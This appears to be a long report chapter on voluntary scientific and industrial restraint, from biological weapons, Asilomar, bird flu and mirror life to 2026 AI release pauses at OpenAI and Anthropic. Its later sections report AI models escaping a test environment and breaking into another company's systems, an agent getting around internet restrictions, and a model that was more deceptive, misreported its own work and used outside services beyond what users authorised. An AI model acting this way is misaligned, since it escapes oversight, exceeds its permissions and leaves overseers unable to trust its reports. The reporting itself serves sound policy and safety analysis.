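In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited its research to defence. The United States had spent more than 25 years developing the weapons, but it gave up little of military value. Officials thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. Cheap germ weapons would also have helped poorer countries more than the United States.

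In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries agreed jointly not to develop or keep biological weapons. Members may still keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. This makes cheating hard to detect, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

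The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. From about 1974 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

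Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Lewis Strauss had predicted this kind of disbelief in 1949, when he argued against publicly renouncing the hydrogen bomb. Inspections might have caught the Soviet Union and would have let the United States show that it had stopped. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the American government rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

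### Gene splicing: a short pause that scientists kept

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the risks. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses.

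About 150 people, by ISAAA AfriCenter's count, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause and to match precautions to risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an ordinary lab bench, but riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these proposals into guidelines. The NIH began relaxing them within about three years, as tests and experience suggested most of the work was much safer than people had feared.

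Berg reported that scientists everywhere kept to the pause, although nobody could enforce it. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the list of postponed work was short. Many scientists were also eager to use the new method, so they had a strong reason to agree on rules that would let them resume.

The rules hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's former germ-warfare centre. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first by using chemically made DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover. But strict rules could also attract business. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed strict ordinances on gene splicing, and the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports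 that the company Biogen chose the city for a pilot plant because of the stability they offered.

Critics have objected more to the questions the scientists left out than to the precautions. According to the campaign site Inf'OGM, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said the meeting was about "the means, not the ends". Nearly everyone there was a scientist, and many stood to gain from resuming the work.

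The organisers of Asilomar also left weapons off the agenda. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them. The convention came into force a month after the meeting, while the Soviet Union was building the institutes that would apply gene splicing to weapons. The scientists could hardly have known this, and they probably would not have agreed on anything in four days if they had also tried to settle weapons and human engineering. But because the agenda was so narrow, the meeting succeeded only in laboratory safety.

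More than 300 people attended an Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025. They discussed five broad themes, which Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts with the single safety question of 1975. They issued no joint statement, but over the next three months they drafted 27 "entreaties", including one that condemned biological weapons. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, an entreaty needed only 30 participants as authors or endorsers. Nine tenths of those present could have disagreed with any of them, so the entreaties are better evidence of what worried some participants than of what the meeting as a whole would accept. Campaigners challenged the meeting's right to propose policy at all, arguing in an open statement reproduced in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) that scientists should not regulate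 themselves.

The guidelines that came out of Asilomar may soon disappear. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the new policy would also cover unmodified germs that cause disease in people. It would still apply only to institutions with NIH support.

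### Bird flu: stopping after the experiment

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between people. The researchers hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics feared that an accident, or somebody who copied the work, could start a pandemic.

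The American government had paid for the research but considered its dangers seriously only when the teams were ready to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended, for the first time, that journals publish papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials then found no practical way to give the missing details only to researchers who needed them. A WHO meeting favoured full publication, the board reversed its recommendation after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

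Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves. Unlike the scientists of 1974, they had not set a clear test for resuming, and critics of the work had no say in the decision.

In October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause also affected Fouchier, who received some of his funding from the United States. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a review for risky projects. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the first years, and the government resumed funding for both bird flu teams.

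President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025. Under an NIH notice reproduced by the University of Maine, the agency would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a germ more harmful or easier to spread) in "countries of concern" and places with weak oversight. It would suspend support everywhere else until a new policy was ready.

The new policy took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for work that could cause serious harm to society by changing a germ or its host in any of seven ways, such as helping a germ spread or recreating an extinct one. The virologist Wain-Hobson concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

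Its system of checks is much more elaborate than earlier ones. Scientists must declare in writing whether their projects might qualify. If a project might, a university committee weighs its risks and benefits, and a single national board then decides whether to recommend it. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

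The definition is harder to apply. Agencies may not fund work that meets it, but under a footnote they must weigh the value of potential medicines and vaccines against the harm, so a scientist cannot easily predict whether a given experiment will count. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts interviewed in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

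The suspended projects have to wait until the agencies issue their own guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Nobody outside the government can shorten the wait, whereas the scientists of 1974 knew when they would meet.

The largest gap is privately funded research. A laboratory with no federal funding receives only "strong encouragement" to follow the rules, so a company could still pay for something like the horsepox synthesis. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law.

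### Gene-edited babies: a breach that strengthened the norm

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way the resulting child can pass on. In 2015, as a new editing tool called CRISPR spread quickly, several groups of scientists called for a halt to its use in pregnancies. An international summit that December concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had shown it was safe and society broadly agreed. The summit had no authority over anyone and did not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

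In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists knew of the plan, and some advised against it, but none stopped it or made it public. Colleagues are unlikely to stop a researcher who wants to be first when they have no obvious person or body to report to.

Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. When a Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. Hunt (2026) notes in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that He has since left prison, and editing of this kind is illegal in 70 countries. The norm against such births grew stronger because governments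 did not start treating them as normal.

In March 2019, Berg also joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a formal moratorium. They wanted every country to forbid the use of edited embryos in pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Laboratory research would continue throughout. No global moratorium followed, but some governments have tightened their laws. Japan passed a law in July 2026 that adds criminal penalties, from July 2027, to a prohibition that had none, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. The law still allows basic research under a minister's supervision.

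Much of the agreement rests on the danger to the child, and that danger may be shrinking. The version of CRISPR that He Jiankui used cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, developed in the laboratory of David Liu, who signed the 2019 call, changes a single letter instead. Hunt describes two studies from 2026 that used it on human embryos with much greater precision. Amander Clark, a stem-cell biologist who was not involved, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "a non-starter". Other scientists worried that such work could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

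The researchers say that serious obstacles remain before anyone could safely start a pregnancy this way. But people who object only on safety grounds will stop objecting if the method becomes safe, just as some opponents of the hydrogen bomb found it harder to object once it looked practical. Other objections, such as the fear that parents will choose their children's traits, do not depend on the technique, but people disagree about them far more. American start-ups have already raised money to pursue embryo editing.

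### Mirror life: a warning before anyone could build it

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually assemble one.

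At a US National Science Foundation workshop in 2018, John Glass and 80 or 90 colleagues discussed making mirror cells. Glass later told a panel that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea" and that they expected an "extraordinary tour de force", as DeMarco reports in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant for mirror cells in 2019. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, researchers who received the money later signed the warning against mirror cells.

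That warning appeared in the journal Science in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria.
2. Viruses and many of the microbes that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not attack mirror ones.
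3. Mirror bacteria could find enough food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form.
4. They might therefore spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove them.

Every step of the argument involves uncertainty. Asimov Press counts hundreds of uses of "may" and "possible" in the technical report. Nobody can test the whole argument without making the organism, but researchers can test parts of it by studying mirror molecules, without building anything alive. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Most of the authors began as sceptics. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the German government's biosafety committee examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

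Adamala and colleagues reject the solution that ended the 1974 pause. They think safeguards such as making mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient would not be enough, because evolution or human error might defeat them and someone could fairly easily remove them by engineering. They want no one to make a mirror organism unless strong evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also stop the production of a complete mirror genome and of a full set of mirror proteins, which are two of the steps towards a mirror organism. They would let research continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

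This restraint came at the research stage, since nobody could yet build a mirror cell. Scientists working on the hydrogen bomb had returned to an appealing problem when it looked solvable, but Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, stopped her own work on mirror cells while the field was making progress. "We're not going to do it," she said, as quoted by ZME Science. The decision was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a nearly finished project would have been, because Adamala and her co-authors thought mirror life was at least ten years away and they could make the useful molecules in other ways.

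By late 2026 the warning had wide support but had not led to a binding global halt. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, participants signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts, while Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group formed to recommend where to set them.

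The American policy of July 2026 has the most force, because a footnote includes mirror organisms in the research that federal agencies may not fund. But Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had banned the work by law. According to BBC Science Focus, no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, so the halt seems to be holding. Like the ban on blinding lasers, though, it has not yet been seriously tested.

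Agreement on mirror life has come more easily than it did on bird flu. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists who have long defended gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that mirror organisms fail their test for acceptable experiments. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, replies that the bird flu work fails the same test. Treating the two differently is defensible if mirror life is far more dangerous, as it probably is. But laboratories and careers also already depended on flu research, while almost none depended on mirror cells.

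Researchers disagree about how early to stop. The most likely route to a mirror cell is to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts and then repeat the process with mirror parts. Adamala and colleagues want most synthetic-cell research to continue because of its scientific value, so the field will keep getting closer to a mirror cell. In July 2026 a team announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that could feed, grow and copy itself. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) suggests that mirror life may now arrive sooner than the 15 years that seemed likely in 2024, although *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gives a range of ten to 30 years. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) favours having researchers and the public decide at points along the way whether to continue.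 Two of its five authors had signed the warning in *Science*.

Such decisions would have to come before the last step. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND study, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It says some scientists may try anyway, because they doubt the danger or think they can control it, and recommends working openly with China in particular. That seems realistic, since scientists from Shenzhen and Tianjin co-wrote the original warning. DeMarco estimates the cost at about half a billion dollars, which also limits how many people need to agree, at least until the work becomes cheaper.

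### Leaving dangerous viruses out of AI models

AI models trained on genetic sequences can now predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA. They could help people design medicines or more dangerous germs. The 2026 American policy mostly doesn't restrict this work. It applies to plans to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer, but it doesn't prohibit the design work unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will otherwise monitor developments.

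Some AI developers have voluntarily left data on dangerous viruses out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model that it trained on DNA from across the tree of life and released with open weights in 2025. It excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. The exclusion worked on the released model, which did little better than chance in the developers' tests of its predictions about proteins from human viruses.

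Excluding the data did not prevent people who downloaded the model's weights from adding it themselves. Rice University reports that within a month a user had done so and posted the altered model online. Participants at the 2025 meeting took this as proof that safety built into a model will fail without shared and enforceable rules on its use. The incident shows that someone could bypass the exclusion quickly, but not how capable the altered model was.

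James Black and colleagues later measured this by retraining Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The retrained model got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It was only slightly better than chance at identifying variants of the covid virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Retraining recovered some of the missing ability, but this experiment did not produce a reliable tool for designing viruses.

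Leaving data on human viruses out of a model's training therefore hinders people who lack the skill or equipment to retrain the model, but it does little to stop experts. It should work better when the developer also keeps the weights private. It also makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines against those viruses.

One of the entreaties from the 2025 meeting proposes "data access levels" for biological AI, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter controls for riskier data. It concedes that these levels would need other measures alongside them, such as checks on users. The levels would also come too late to restrict the many virus genomes that anyone can already download from public databases, so they could help most with data that scientists have not yet published.

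## Decisions to withhold, limit or pause AI systems

Developers can limit what a model learns by leaving dangerous data out of its training. Companies that make general-purpose AI have more often trained a model in full and then decided who could use it. In 2026, some of them also began to pause training.

### GPT-2 and Google's chatbot

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible English. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. According to Mint, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

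By then outsiders had copied it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had trained his own version and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and reasoned that people with bad intentions could afford it too. Leahy's restraint did not prevent the release of a copy, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

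OpenAI gave up little by delaying, since it had no product to sell. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already public. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake, because OpenAI could not have undone publication. The delay did give sceptics an example to cite whenever a company later called a model too dangerous to release.

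Google held back for longer and lost much more. By 2021 its engineers had built LaMDA, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Managers refused its developers' requests to release it to the public, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of those developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to start a chatbot company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, about ten weeks later. When Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

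Google's managers had worried about releasing chatbots partly because of the risk to the company's reputation, as they had with face recognition. Clearview's success did not lead Google to sell face search, but ChatGPT led it to drop its caution about chatbots within months. The most likely reason is that Clearview took no customers from Google, whereas people could use a chatbot instead of Google's search engine.

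### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too powerful to release widely yet. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Mint, Anthropic said the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before hackers had a similar tool. The partners included Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike.

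Anthropic put off general sales and agreed to pay for the first $100 million of its partners' use. After that it would charge them five times the price of its previous best model, so it may not have lost money in the end.

The head start for defenders lasted months. On 9 November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and the research group Epoch AI gave it the highest score to that date on an index that combines many benchmarks. Seven months after the April announcement, anyone could probably use a model with more general ability than the one Anthropic withheld. Greater general ability does not necessarily mean greater skill at hacking, though, and a developer can add safeguards that block some requests.

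### OpenAI's three decisions

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 extended to training. The leading companies had already planned for this in their written safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features those policies share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI must reduce the risk before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, regardless of its plans for the model. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

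Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

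OpenAI was also concerned because in July some of its other models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both developments. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also postponed its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

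Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring increased the monitored models' computing needs by an estimated 20 per cent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement.

The next pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that run permanently. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after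 11 days. Unlike the flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012, OpenAI had announced a clear test for starting again, although it also judged whether it had passed.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train later models from the same base. By mid-November it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision left it with an older flagship for several weeks.

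### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic announced a broader set of limits on 30 November. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the pause on releases would last until Anthropic got better at flagging misuse.

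Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

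### Caution or publicity?

A company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Mint pointed out that Anthropic had built and tested Mythos itself, and stood to gain if people thought the model was far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic also had reason to keep up the excitement because its annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

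Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, and several major software makers had joined Project Glasswing. Their participation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic was offering them free use of a powerful tool, which a sensible company would accept even if it thought the danger modest. The flaws are better evidence, because Apple's engineers can tell whether a flaw in Apple's software is real, and a false claim would soon have embarrassed Anthropic in front of the people it most wanted to impress.

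The warning was probably both true and good for business. If Mythos had not been dangerous, Anthropic would presumably have sold it to everyone, as it had sold its earlier models, so the decision counts as restraint under the three conditions used for Google's face recognition. It is much less clear that the decision meets AI Impacts' stricter test, which requires giving up substantial value for the sake of other people.

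GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example of restraint. Altman categorized the decision as "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the decision looks more like dropping a faulty product than giving up something valuable. But Jain said the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and some customers might have preferred it for that.

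A shortage of computing power is another possible motive for slowing down, though it explains the August pause poorly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so heavily used. That week Altman told staff that he was open to a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, and a company short of computing power gives up less by pausing. But Astra's customers arrived only in September, after the August pause, and a company that only wanted to save computing power would not have added 20 per cent to the cost of running its models.

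Sceptics about Anthropic argue instead that even a sincere leading company gains if everyone slows down, because its rivals then find it harder to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public, while telling investors of a possible market of $30 trillion. This objection was somewhat weaker by late November, because Epoch AI rated GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Fable 5.2 and Anthropic had delayed its next model without waiting for anyone to join it.

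The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes. Anthropic's restraint will be tested more in January if Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished. Google gave up its caution about chatbots under similar competitive pressure.

Whatever their motives, the companies made all these decisions themselves. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is wrong in principle because the risks fall on everyone. It points out that governments don't let drug makers or food producers be the only judges of whether their products are safe. It wants governments, universities and civil society to help set the level of risk at which a company must refuse to release a model. Outsiders had no part in OpenAI's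 2026 decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, though they could praise or criticise it.

### Not releasing and not building

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

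The events of 2026 support Anthropic's answer. The incidents of July and September happened during testing and training, so withholding the models from release would not have prevented them. Thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company can use it to build the next one. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they work themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

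Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by outsiders, which was the main fear about GPT-2 and Mythos. But, like withholding weights, it also shuts out independent researchers and defenders. If the gap between internal and public models grows, governments and voters will judge the danger by public models that are much less capable than the internal ones.

Most of the decisions of 2026 stopped one activity and left others going:

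| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General sale of Mythos Preview | Partners' use of it, and work on later models |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run, and Astra work that fell short of the new rules | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
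| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training from the same base model |
| Anthropic, November | The next model's pretraining, general releases, and full internal use of one model | Research with existing models |

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be enough if the danger began at release. But the distinction between developing a technology and using it, which Oppenheimer agreed was sharp for weapons, is much less sharp for AI, because a company whose unreleased model writes its code is already using that model.

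Both companies now have rules for the period before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when staff know least about how a model will behave, they rely mainly on isolating and monitoring it.

Anthropic's rule on self-improvement makes any newly trained model that advances the frontier wait 14 days before helping to develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and compares this to a control rod in a reactor. A fixed wait makes little difference while each new model takes many months to build, but it matters more as AI shortens that time. However fast the research becomes, a chain in which each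 model helps to build the next can have at most 26 steps a year with a 14-day wait, and four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule does not limit the size of each step, though, and older models can continue the research during the wait.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown within days of one another.

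Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued roughly as follows:

1. AI is improving much faster than before, mainly because it now helps to build its successors.
2. Methods for understanding and controlling it are not keeping up.
3. Researchers could learn much of what they need from today's models if they had more time.
4. So developers should slow down, preferably together, so that none of them loses its place by being careful.

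The first premise has some outside support. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. To support the second, Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

The third premise is the least certain. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone could say the same in 2028 about the models of 2026. Amodei would reply that today's models already deceive people, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. That is plausible, but if more powerful systems go wrong in new ways, the extra time will help less than he hopes.

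His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards immediately, since laws take time.

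Amodei (2026) distinguishes pacing AI development from halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves some countries out. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone joined it. The question matters because the other two reasons would count against even a perfectly enforced pause, and the claim that people can build AI safely is the one that supporters of a pause dispute.

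### Common limits and how to measure them

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown a week before Amodei. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One of his reasons was that OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and had found in tests that this was becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

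Pachocki also wrote that the best argument he knew for going faster was that defenders will need powerful and trustworthy AI to protect people from dangerous AI. He accepted that such systems are necessary but thought the need should not become "an excuse for recklessness". The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

On 22 November he proposed, more specifically, that developers commit to "common limits" on their models and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea.

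The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

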